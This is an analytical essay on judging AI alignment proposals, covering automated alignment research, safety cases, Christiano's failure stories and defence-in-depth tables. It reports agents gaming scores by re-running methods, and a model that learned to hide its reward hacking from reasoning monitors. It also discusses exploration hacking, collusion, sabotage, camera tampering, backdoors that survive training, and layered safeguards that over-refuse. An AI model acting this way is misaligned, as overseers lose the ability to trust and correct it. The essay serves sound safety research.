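The optimizer's curse also favoured the agents in this comparison. Their score for each failure was the best of roughly 150 noisy results, which Chen and colleagues caution biases it upwards, while there were only about four human ideas per failure. If all the methods were equally good and all the scores equally noisy, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high and the best of four only about 1.0. The real methods weren't equally good, so we can't tell from this how much of the agents' lead was luck, but they would probably have come out ahead even if their ideas were no better than the humans'.

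Some of the agents tried to exploit this. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had re-run the same method in the hope of a better score. One agent reasoned that replication was rational because "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 attempts became a reported winner, and the only one to reach the top three for its failure was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

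The agents could repeatedly run experiments and revise their ideas after seeing a score. The people could do neither, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison between humans and AI. They add that the participants may not have been the strongest alignment researchers, and that people at the leading companies may have more time, resources and reason to do well. They conclude that agents can find promising methods on a scale that people can't match, and that people can then refine them. This conclusion would hold even if the scores reflected a good deal of luck.

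### How many ideas are there in 1,601 methods?

The agents' list of methods was much less varied than its length suggests. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Both approaches already dominated the existing literature.

Chen and colleagues tried to widen the search on jailbreaks by giving each of the five agents a different human idea to start from. At first, the team's methods were as varied as if it had used nearly four of the eight families of method in the literature equally often. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, the figure was about 1.3 families, the same as for teams without any human ideas, and the final scores were no better.

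This matters for the bad-lot objection, because 150 versions of one idea cover far fewer of the possible approaches than 150 different ideas would. If the idea won't work on more capable systems, all the versions will probably fail. Their similarity also makes the winner's score less reliable. Close variants are likely to be about equally good, so luck has more influence on which one ranks first, as in the upper rows of Smith and Winkler's table.

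The agents could be more original when a separate experiment let them test only methods that an AI judge rated surprising enough. The best surprising method did much better than the usual kind in the audit for power seeking, but worse in the audit for sycophancy. The usual search had therefore missed a better method in one of the two audits, though two cases are too few to tell how often this happens.

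### Larger models

Twelve agents spent a week trying to improve an open model with 32 billion parameters on all ten dimensions of a safety audit at once. The list of dimensions was slightly different and included child safety and help with self-harm. The highest-scoring version got 48 points out of 100 but failed a separate check because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed got only 22 points. Ranking on safety alone would have put the 48-point version first, even though it looked safe partly because it was unhelpful. The 22-point version improved on every dimension, but it closed only 9 per cent of the gap on giving people harmful help.

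Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to what AI companies do. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its finished models. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on the alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released version of Opus 4.8 scores 72 per cent.

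This is impressive for so little work, and it suggests that automated researchers could soon take over part of the job. But both figures come from the same audit, and the 72 per cent is an existing product's score, not a standard of safety. The 65 per cent may also be slightly too high, because it is the best of more than 50 scores from a search that was optimising for the audit itself, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

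The study differs most from the hardest part of alignment in its choice of failures. Chen and colleagues note that a new or rare failure would give the agents nothing to improve, because it would have no benchmark. They also didn't check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage of training that worries Hubinger most.

### When the measure itself goes wrong

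Testing the winner again removes luck, but it doesn't help if training has changed what the test measures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a recent Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

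Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would therefore have seen a large improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the number that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

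In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

If someone had ranked these two runs by how rarely the model's reasoning mentioned a shortcut, the run with the penalty would have won easily, even though its model had become worse at what the ranking was meant to measure. Repeating the measurement, or adding a held-out test that also relied on reading the model's reasoning, would only have increased confidence in the wrong result. Google found the problem by examining the solutions as well as the reasoning.

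That was possible because the solutions contained signs of cheating that Google knew how to look for. By contrast, Cheng mentions that when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody knew the model was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, because the benchmark for this came later. This ability could help a model hide its intentions.

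## Ruling out rival proposals and ruling out ways to fail

People often reach a favourite proposal by ruling out its rivals rather than by scoring them. They argue that human feedback will fail once models become more capable than the people judging them, that a ban on advanced AI won't last, and that debate won't work on fuzzy tasks, and they settle on whatever is left. Philosophers call this eliminative reasoning. It looks safer than ranking because a refuted proposal is rejected however well it scored.

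### Two labour wards in Vienna

Between 1841 and 1846, childbed fever killed about 9.9 per cent of the women in the Vienna General Hospital's first labour ward and 3.9 per cent in its second. *Eliminative Abduction* (Alexander Bird, 2010) describes how Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor there, worked out why the rates differed.

Overcrowding and bad air couldn't explain the difference in deaths, because both wards had them. Nor could the medical students' rough examinations in the first ward, because childbirth itself did far more damage. A priest walked through that ward on his way to the dying, which might have terrified the patients, so Semmelweis had him take another route. He also had the women there give birth on their sides instead of their backs, but just as many died after these changes.

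Then a colleague was wounded during a post-mortem and died of the wound, with the same symptoms as the women. The students came to the first ward from dissecting corpses, while the midwives in the second ward did no dissections. Semmelweis made the students wash their hands in chlorinated water. From 1847 to 1858, the death rates in the two wards were 3.6 and 3.1 per cent.

Bird points out that Semmelweis never had to decide which explanation was best. He showed that the priest made no difference, rather than ranking the priest as a less likely cause. Bird calls this pattern "Holmesian inference", after Sherlock Holmes. It has three premises: the fact has an explanation, the listed hypotheses are the only ones that could explain it, and the evidence has refuted all but one. If all three are true, the remaining hypothesis must be true.

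Van Fraassen would question the second premise, and Bird concedes that Semmelweis's first list probably didn't satisfy it. Ruling out five hypotheses made infection likely, but the handwashing settled the matter. It changed one thing and left the rest of the ward as it was, so it counted against rival explanations that Semmelweis had never thought of.

Even then, the evidence showed only that something on the students' hands was killing women and that washing removed it. Semmelweis insisted that the cause was matter from corpses, and that the same kind of decaying matter caused every case everywhere. Bird thinks this overreach was one reason other doctors rejected his findings.

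### The hypothesis called "something else"

Suppose six hypotheses are equally likely and one of them must be true. If we refute five, the sixth is certain. Now suppose there is also a 0.5 chance that the truth is something nobody has listed. Each of the six starts at 1/12, or about 0.08. If the evidence refutes five and doesn't favour either the sixth or the catch-all, the sixth rises to

(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/2) = 1/7, or about 0.14.

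The catch-all rises to 0.86. The sixth hypothesis has beaten every rival on the list and is still probably false.

| Starting chance of "something else" | Survivor's chance after five refutations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |

Even if the unlisted hypotheses start with a combined probability of just 0.1, the one listed hypothesis that survives reaches only 0.6, because each refutation raises the probability of the unlisted hypotheses too.

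Physicists were once in roughly this position with gravity. *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning* (McCoy, 2021) recounts the philosopher John Earman's study of how general relativity became accepted. Einstein had argued that a few natural requirements led almost inevitably to his equations, and for decades few physicists looked for other theories. When they finally searched seriously, they found what Earman calls a "zoo" of alternatives. He concludes that the earlier physicists weren't justified in giving general relativity a high probability.

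A longer list is only a partial remedy. McCoy argues that a short list may leave out the truth, but that evidence can't narrow a list of every logical possibility down to anything useful. Earman suggested sorting theories of gravity into classes and designing experiments that rule out whole classes. McCoy thinks this helps but still requires someone to justify the classification. We can justify one when we search for a lost aircraft, because we know how far it could have flown.

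Bird's answer is less demanding. To know that a list of explanations is complete enough, we need to consider only those that could easily have been true. This standard is reasonable for a hospital ward, but it helps less with AI systems that nobody has built, because people disagree about which possibilities are remote.

### What happens to a plan when its rivals fail

Refuting a plan's rivals can hurt the plan, whereas refuting a theory's rivals should help the theory at least a little, even if most of the benefit goes to the catch-all.

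Suppose alignment is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one. Each of six plans has a 0.4 chance of working if it is easy and a 0.02 chance if it is hard. In either case, the plans succeed or fail independently. Before we learn anything, each plan has a 0.21 chance of working.

Now five of the plans fail. That would happen with probability 0.6⁵, or 0.078, if the problem were easy, and 0.98⁵, or 0.904, if it were hard. So the chance that the problem is easy drops from 0.5 to about 0.08, and the sixth plan's chance of working becomes

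(0.08 × 0.4) + (0.92 × 0.02), or about 0.05.

| Rival plans that have failed | Chance that the problem is easy | Chance that the sixth plan works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

In the bottom row, the sixth plan is the best of the six only because the other five have failed, and its chance of working is a quarter of what it was. Someone who writes "every other approach has failed, so we should put our hopes in this one" may be right about where to put the effort, but those failures are a reason to be less confident that this approach will work.

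How the rivals' failures affect the sixth plan depends on why they failed. If one plan failed because its developer ran out of money, and that was equally likely whether the problem was easy or hard, the failure is not evidence about difficulty and the sixth plan's chances don't change. Two plans can also depend on opposite facts. If one needs AI progress to be slow and another needs it to be fast, evidence of fast progress makes the first less likely to work and the second more likely. And if we knew that one of the six plans worked, five failures would make us certain of the sixth, as with rival theories.

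Researchers can also learn from failures how to repair the remaining plan, but the repair needs to help if the problem is hard, as it probably is after five failures. A repair that helped only in the easy case, even if it made the sixth plan certain to work there, would raise the plan's overall chance only to about 0.10. A repair that helped only in the hard case would have to raise the plan's chance there from 0.02 to about 0.19 to bring the overall chance back to 0.21. Researchers who point to what they have learned from failed approaches therefore need to show that it helps with the difficulties that made those approaches fail.

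### Crossing off the ways to fail

We can also apply elimination to our own plan rather than its rivals, by listing the ways it could fail and trying to rule them out.

Safety engineers have worked out this method in some detail. They often write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has some property, such as being safe. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) proposes judging such a case by the reasons for doubt that it removes. Under this approach, a successful test counts only if we can say which doubt it eliminates.

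Engineers call a reason for doubt a "defeater", and there are three types. Suppose someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater casts doubt on the conclusion (Tweety is a penguin). An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence (Tweety is really a bat). An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the conclusion (Tweety is a bird of a flying species, but too young to fly).

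The paper's main example is the keypad on a medical device, whose designers want to show that it won't cause people to enter wrong numbers. They list three possible causes: people might hit two keys at once, misread ambiguous markings, or press once and have the device register two presses. To rule out ambiguous markings, they cite an expert review that found none and logs from a trial that show no user errors. Each piece of evidence can itself be doubted. The experts might have reviewed an old design, or the people in the trial might have been unusual. The designers eventually eliminate four of the six doubts about the markings, which the paper writes as 4|6. This is a tally, not a probability, and it is useful to know which two doubts are still open.

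The argument on the map assumes that the keypad is fine if the designers have dealt with every fault they identified. The defeater attached to that step, which would interest van Fraassen, is that they may have missed a relevant fault.

Goodenough and colleagues admit that people can always raise more doubts, and that at some point engineers decide they have dealt with enough and move on. A later set of slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015), describes an eliminative argument as one that identifies all sources of doubt. This is a demanding standard, and no one can tell from the tally whether a team has met it. A careless team that thinks of two doubts and removes both gets 2|2, while a careful team that thinks of twenty and removes eighteen gets 18|20.

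The written list does give other people something to criticise. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) recommend defeaters partly for this reason, as a way to record sceptical debate and so guard against confirmation bias.

### Safety cases for AI systems

Researchers have begun to write arguments of this kind about alignment. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, perhaps by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. To argue that this is safe, the company has to defend four claims:

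- Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
- Debaters who play that well give wrong answers only in a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low after release.
- Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The sketch is useful mainly as a list of what could go wrong. The agent might avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. That would undercut the first claim, because a long training run would no longer be evidence of good play. A dishonest debater might rebut the second claim by winning with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. Human judges might also reward wrong answers too often. Buhl and colleagues believe their new form of debate avoids obfuscated arguments, if a further assumption about stability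 holds. They don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, though they list several ideas. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case for alignment along these lines.

This is more informative than claiming that debate is promising or that it beats amplification, because readers can see which doubts about whether debate would be adequate are still open and ask how likely each one is to be fatal.

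Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) take the process further in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagine a company whose robots work alongside people and which wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. The risk is that the agent is scheming. They start from a safety case published by Google DeepMind and keep a numbered table of defeaters, or challenges to the case, some still open. Three concern the company's ability to shut the agent down if it misbehaves. There may be a delay between noticing the problem and responding, the agent may become more capable during the period the case covers, and its code may already be inside robots that customers have bought.

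Barrett and colleagues say their main finding is that searching for doubts changed the design as well as the argument. But the whole exercise took place on paper, with the researchers playing the parts of the people involved.

### An algorithm, then a story of its failure

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes how Paul Christiano searches for alignment algorithms by elimination. He alternates between thinking of a plausible algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. The failure he cares about is "egregious misalignment", in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction. If the story is consistent with what he knows about the world, even if it is unlikely, he rejects the algorithm and looks for another.

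He begins with human feedback. An AI system predicts what its cameras will show if it follows a plan, and people rate the predicted video. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan that secretly gains control of the cameras and feeds them false video, which looks better to the raters than any real future would.

One response is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they have missed, as in amplification and debate. Christiano argues that these methods could fail because the system may learn about the world through an enormous search that nobody can break into pieces for the assistants. The system may then have information that someone has tampered with a computer out of view, while the raters and their assistants cannot access that information.

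Christiano next considers searching only for models of the world that people can understand. In his story of how this fails, the system learns to simulate the world atom by atom and reads its predictions straight off the simulation. Facts at the human level, such as whether the cameras are working, add complexity without improving the predictions, so the search leaves them out. He then noticed that this story contradicts itself, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer. But a system could still use concepts that are simpler than ours and alien to us, which would cause the same problem.

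This back-and-forth is fast because it is easier to describe one way an algorithm could fail than to predict how it will behave in practice. It can succeed by producing a precise algorithm that nobody can break, or by producing failure stories that together explain why alignment is impossible without further assumptions. The second result would help show which kind of bad lot we have.

Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works at 25 to 50 per cent, meaning a strategy for which he and others couldn't come up with a plausible story of egregious misalignment. Such a strategy could still have a fatal flaw. If seven in ten such strategies had none, the chance of finding an adequate one this way would be about 18 to 35 per cent. Christiano didn't expect a proof of safety. At best, he thought, there would be convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to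 find a failure story, and experiments could still turn up unforeseen problems.

### Builder and Breaker

Christiano's research group later presented the method as a dialogue between a Builder, who makes proposals, and a Breaker, who looks for counterexamples. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski treats this as a cooperative game in which the Breaker guards against accepting a bad plan and the Builder guards against discarding a good one. The Builder aims for an argument that rests on a few plausible, explicit assumptions. The Breaker attacks an assumption or a gap in the reasoning.

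Demski warns readers not to mistake Breaker's moves for predictions. Breaker might ask what happens if a system trained on human approval learns to manipulate the people who give it. Breaker is only pointing out that a manipulative system could earn the same approval as an honest one, so approval alone can't rule out manipulation.

Builder can also argue that a plan will probably be safe, and can dismiss a counterexample by giving a reason to think it unlikely. Demski adds that one unlikely counterexample may suggest many others like it, which together may be too likely to dismiss.

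A commenter on the post objects that the game leads researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter gives the example of a model that has learned from ordinary data and then gets rewards for approaching diamonds. If the model starts with a good concept of diamonds and only a hazy one of its own training, the rewards might make it care about diamonds rather than the rewards themselves. The commenter argues that researchers could investigate this with experiments, but in the game Breaker points out that the model might come to care about rewards, and the researchers abandon a simple method for a complicated one.

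Demski replies that Builder is free to make exactly this argument, and that a good player returns to discarded ideas when the others get stuck. Researchers who treat every counterexample as final are playing the game badly.

That is a better defense of the probabilistic game than of Christiano's worst-case version, in which an unlikely story is enough to reject a plan. Suppose a simple plan has one known failure story, with a 0.1 chance of coming true, and a 0.1 chance of failing in some unlisted way. If the two are independent, the plan has a 0.81 chance of working. A more complicated plan has no known failure story, but because people understand it less well, it has a 0.4 chance of an unlisted failure. The worst-case rule rejects the first plan and keeps the second, which has only a 0.6 chance of working. The rule may still be a good way to look for new ideas, but it's a poor way to choose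 which plan to use.

### Is everyone missing the same problem?

In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed about a dozen research plans and argued that most didn't address the central difficulty, which he had described in *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022). He expects that AI systems will at some point start to work well in areas far from anything they trained on, and that their alignment won't carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He compares it to evolution, which shaped humans to have children, but humans invented birth control once they became capable enough.

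Some people hope to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that this assumes the problem is already solved, because we don't know how to keep a system aimed at truth, or at anything else, through a sudden jump in its abilities. Others want to train a second system to report what the first one knows. He expects the first system to develop new concepts quickly, and the second to stop understanding them just when its reports matter most. He thinks dividing the work among many narrow AI services would either give up the abilities that make advanced AI worth having or produce a service that is itself dangerous.

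Soares warns that his dialogues are with imaginary versions of these researchers, and that he has probably misunderstood some of the plans. He is more favourable to John Wentworth's work on whether different minds form the same natural concepts. He doesn't expect it to succeed, but thinks success would solve a large part of the problem. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas like that one, he writes, he would start to think the odds were favourable. As things stood, he predicted "death by problem not assailed". His view that many such agendas would improve the odds is consistent with a simple calculation: a hundred independent agendas with a 0.02 chance each would have a 0.87 chance of producing at least one success.

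Christiano answered that he hadn't seen this problem cause any plan to fail. The existing strategies he had examined failed for more basic reasons that he could spell out: a system deceives its trainers, its concepts don't match ours, or a debater exploits the weaknesses of human judges. If several plans survived all of these and then failed for the same deeper reason, he would want a name for it. But he knew of no such plans, so he didn't see what pattern the sharp left turn was supposed to summarise. He found Soares's argument too vague to assess, and suspected that the vagueness hid serious flaws.

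Another researcher complained that this approach would systematically ignore the problems nobody can yet describe. Christiano compared the complaint to telling a cryptographer not to bother blocking a known way of intercepting messages, because the real difficulty is that security is hard. Cryptographers make progress by defending against the attacks they can describe. Someone else suggested adding a third character to the story, an engineer at an intelligence agency who is building a quantum computer. That engineer's attack comes from outside the cryptographer's model of what an attacker can do, not from a mistake in the cryptographer's reasoning.

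Christiano and Soares agree that the plans they discuss have serious unsolved problems, but disagree about whether solving the problems we can describe would count as real progress. Christiano's view of how to do research seems stronger, since nobody can work on a failure that they can't connect to any particular plan. But he conceded that his method would have a serious problem if there were a good argument that plans will fail in a way no concrete story can describe.

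Soares's charge matters more for how confident to be once the research has succeeded on its own terms. A plan that survived every concrete failure story might still work only before the turn. Soares says his view doesn't predict much more warning than we already have, so the good behaviour of today's models can't rule this out. That makes his view hard to refute, which is a weakness in an argument, but it isn't less likely to be correct just because we can't test it yet.

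### Failures that nobody has listed

The bad-lot objection therefore applies to failure modes as well as to proposals. Suppose a plan has five known failure modes, each with a 0.2 chance of ruining it, and a 0.4 chance of being ruined by an unlisted one. If these are all independent, the plan has a 0.20 chance of working (0.8⁵ × 0.6). Eliminating the five known failure modes raises that chance to 0.6, whereas refuting five rival proposals might have lowered it. The chance can't rise above 0.6 unless the risk from unlisted failure modes also falls.

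To get past the limit, we need evidence about the unlisted failures, such as a search that finds no more of them. The reasoning about failed searches works better here than it did for rival plans, because having more ways to fail never makes a plan more likely to succeed. If searchers would miss a real flaw half the time, finding nothing raises the chance that there is no further flaw from 0.6 to 0.75. If they would miss it 95 per cent of the time, finding nothing raises that chance only to 0.61. People looking for flaws in a plan to control something much cleverer than themselves could easily miss them that often.

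It also matters whether a team is still finding new flaws. If a team has fixed all twenty flaws it has found, but found the last one yesterday, it has good reason to expect another.

Developers could plant flaws to measure how many their reviewers find. If the reviewers catch 16 of 20, they miss about one in five. If they then search for real flaws and find none, the 0.6 in the example would rise to 0.88. This assumes that real flaws are no harder to find than planted ones, which is doubtful if a capable system is trying to hide the real ones.

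A more systematic search would help too. Engineers in the chemical industry go through a design part by part and ask what would happen if each flow stopped, reversed or became too large, which turns up hazards that no one would have thought to list. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI developers' approach to safety cases and urges them to borrow from established safety engineering. Its worked example includes deceptive alignment as a hazard. Less formally, Barrett and colleagues suggest taking a decision-maker's vague unease seriously and looking for the doubt behind it. They also ask decision-makers to write down what they don't understand and whether it matters.

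Another approach is to rule out many failures at once. Semmelweis could show that something on the students' hands was to blame without knowing what it was. Buhl and colleagues want to do something similar for exploration hacking. If they could show that an agent isn't passing up rewards it could have earned, they wouldn't have to define scheming or imagine the agent's reasons for it. Christiano describes a related step for a plan that has survived for a while, which is to ask why failure stories seem impossible and try to turn the answer into an argument that there can't be any. The proof about Scientist AI's predictor is an attempt at such an argument. Any failure nobody listed would then have to come from the proof's assumptions, which are at least written down.

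Assumptions can fail as well, so Demski suggests counting how many could be false while still leaving a sound argument for safety. Suppose there are three assumptions and three arguments for safety, each relying on a different pair. If any one assumption is false, one argument still holds, so the safety margin is one. A single argument that needs all its assumptions has a margin of zero. Demski says we would love to have even a margin of zero for AI.

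Finally, developers can limit the damage from an unlisted failure and make it likely that people find out about it. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper after a fixed period, and then the company resets the data centre. An unpredicted failure can show up as a bad paper, and the developers can train against it. This only works while a few mistakes can't cause a disaster, so Buhl and colleagues have to assume that the agent isn't extremely superhuman.

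## Combining proposals when none is adequate alone

Perhaps no single proposal has to be adequate. Suppose an AI company trains a model on human feedback, monitors its internal activity for signs of lying, and runs it on computers with no outside connection. If any one of these could prevent a disaster by itself, a disaster can happen only when all three fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes must all line up before anything can get through.

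Dung and Mai point out that almost every safety-critical industry relies on defence in depth, and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its approach to safety. A combination of methods is itself a proposal, so we still have to ask whether it is adequate, but it could be even if none of its parts is.

### The case for many partial solutions

Supporters of stacking argue that we aren't doomed without a single, complete solution to alignment. Engineers give bridges wide safety margins and extra supports that can carry the load if others fail, rather than trying to make them indestructible. Computer security works in a similar way, even though attackers actively look for weaknesses. Proving a whole system secure takes a great deal of work where it is possible at all, and a proof about the code doesn't help if someone tricks an employee.

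On this view, a method can be worth using even if it is known to fail in certain situations, as long as another method keeps the AI system out of them. Developers can try to give the system good goals, limit its abilities, and contain it in case its goals are bad. Limiting its abilities also means the other defences don't have to be as strong.

One objection is that a system clever enough to defeat one defence could defeat them all. Supporters reply that the system wouldn't know which defences it faced and might set off an alarm while finding out. This is a good reply if the system is meeting the defences for the first time, but a weaker one if it has read the published safety research or helps the company do that research.

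### How much do extra layers help?

Dung and Mai compare one method that fails one time in a hundred with ten methods that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, and a disaster requires all of them to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one fails they all do, the chance is one in ten.

The failures of real methods are probably partly correlated. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a shared cause defeats every method, such as people's inability to judge the work of a superhuman system. Otherwise, each method fails independently 30 per cent of the time. Each method's overall failure rate is then 44 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). Someone who tested three methods separately and multiplied their failure rates would expect all three to fail together 8.5 per cent of the time. The true figure is about 22 per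 cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³).

| Number of methods | Chance that all fail, by multiplying | True chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 19% | 27% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 22% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 20.0% |

Adding more methods cannot bring the chance that they all fail below 20 per cent, which is the chance of the shared cause. Improving each method hardly helps either. With three methods, halving each one's independent chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.15 lowers the combined figure only to 20.3 per cent, while halving the chance of the shared cause lowers it to about 12 per cent.

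We could also add a fourth method that fails half the time, independently of the shared cause. Although less reliable than the other three, it would cut the chance of total failure from 22 to 11 per cent. A fourth method of the original kind would cut it only to 21 per cent. This is why Dung and Mai think research should often favour a method that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often.

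### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

To find out which methods share weaknesses, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them:

- Cost: developers can't or won't accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- Deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
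- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people supervising them.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Evaluation: judging a task isn't much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: what a model learns from alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table, "X" means Dung and Mai think the condition could make the technique fail, and "?" means they marked the case as unclear.

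| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | X | X | – | X | X | X |
| AI feedback | – | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Weak-to-strong | – | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Debate | ? | X | – | X | X | X | X |
| Representation engineering | – | – | X | – | – | – | X |
| Scientist AI | X | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
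| Iterated amplification | X | – | – | – | – | – | X |

The entries are Dung and Mai's judgements, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. They don't count collusion as a risk for human feedback, because the training signal comes directly from people, but they do for AI feedback, because the model giving the feedback might collude with the model receiving it. They expect debate to fail at some level of capability, by analogy with gorillas, who couldn't reliably judge a debate between humans. They had to guess whether AI feedback is vulnerable to emergent misalignment, because the original experiments mainly used OpenAI's models and the public doesn't know whether OpenAI trained those models with AI feedback. They marked an X because AI feedback changes a model through the same kind of algorithm as human feedback.

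Dung and Mai's table and text also disagree in places, and the version published in July 2026 has the same mismatches as the 2025 preprint. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. They mark Scientist AI as unclear on capability in the table, but in the text they call capability a failure mode, because agency might emerge in a very capable system and even a chatbot without goals could manipulate people.

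Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure modes, but the discrepancy between their table and text affects the recommendation of amplification. It has two failure modes in the table, the same number as representation engineering, which is much cheaper, and four in the text. Scientist AI still does well, with two definite failure modes and one unclear one. Dung and Mai also consider it more tractable than amplification, since it doesn't depend on people to label data or break up tasks. They doubt that private companies would pay for it and suggest publicly funded projects instead.

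The three cheapest training methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization) share five failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap largely to the methods' use of the same basic training process. Every condition that could make human feedback fail could also make the other two fail, so adding them to human feedback doesn't protect against any of its failure modes.

### Why debate and representation engineering?

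Dung and Mai's favourite pair is debate with representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity. Debate might expose a deceptive model, which could otherwise trick the people examining its internals. Representation engineering covers debate's weaknesses on capability, collusion, emergent misalignment and evaluation. They conclude that the pair "prevents almost all failure modes", if the two methods are compatible. In their discussion, deception is representation engineering's only weakness among those compared, but their table also gives it an X for generalisation. Debate has an X there too, so it doesn't cover that weakness.

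The pair also looks safer in the table than it would be in practice, because the table lists each condition separately. Neither deception nor collusion alone would defeat both methods, but if a model is deceptive and the debaters collude, deception can defeat representation engineering while collusion defeats debate. These conditions may well occur together, since a system capable enough to deceive people is probably also better at colluding and harder to judge.

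Debate is rated well for handling deception, based on formal results that honest strategies succeed, but this rating applies only if debate works in practice. Buhl and colleagues couldn't rule out exploration hacking, one way a deceptive agent might stop debate from working.

Judging by the table alone, Scientist AI and representation engineering would be a better pair, because at least one of them holds up under each of the seven conditions. But if developers won't pay for Scientist AI, they are left with only representation engineering, which has no protection against deception. Debate's main advantage is that developers might be able to afford it.

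### Can the methods work together?

Most of the techniques that are easy to combine share failure modes. Dung and Mai think that human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability-based methods all fit the way companies train models today, in which a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and alignment comes later. Debate and iterated amplification are meant for training in which a model learns its abilities and alignment in the same process. Scientist AI needs a new design and new training methods, and nobody knows whether it could fit into the usual process.

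Some proposals work well together. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to pretraining improves alignment and complements later training, with little effect on general abilities. Others interfere with one another. In the Google training run that Cheng discusses, training pressure on the model's written reasoning made the model mention its shortcuts less often, which would weaken any safety method that relies on reading that reasoning.

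One method can also depend on another instead of backing it up. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines MONA, a training method that reduces reward hacking spread over many steps. According to the paper, MONA needs good oversight to work. If the oversight fails, MONA may fail too, so we shouldn't count the two as separate layers.

Adding layers can also make a system turn away so many harmless requests that few companies would accept it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small, older language model to stop people from getting harmful answers out of it, then tried 100 harmless requests. When each safeguard was tested separately, 60 of the requests were blocked or refused in at least one test. When all seven ran together, 83 were blocked or refused, including 23 that had got through every safeguard on its own.

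### Do the methods fail independently?

There is some direct evidence of alignment methods failing together. In an experiment cited by Dung and Mai, Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model, which made it misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in its prompt. Human feedback, training on good examples and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour) could together fail to remove the backdoor.

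Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. They hoped that several teams writing the same program separately would make different mistakes, so that comparing the versions would reveal errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

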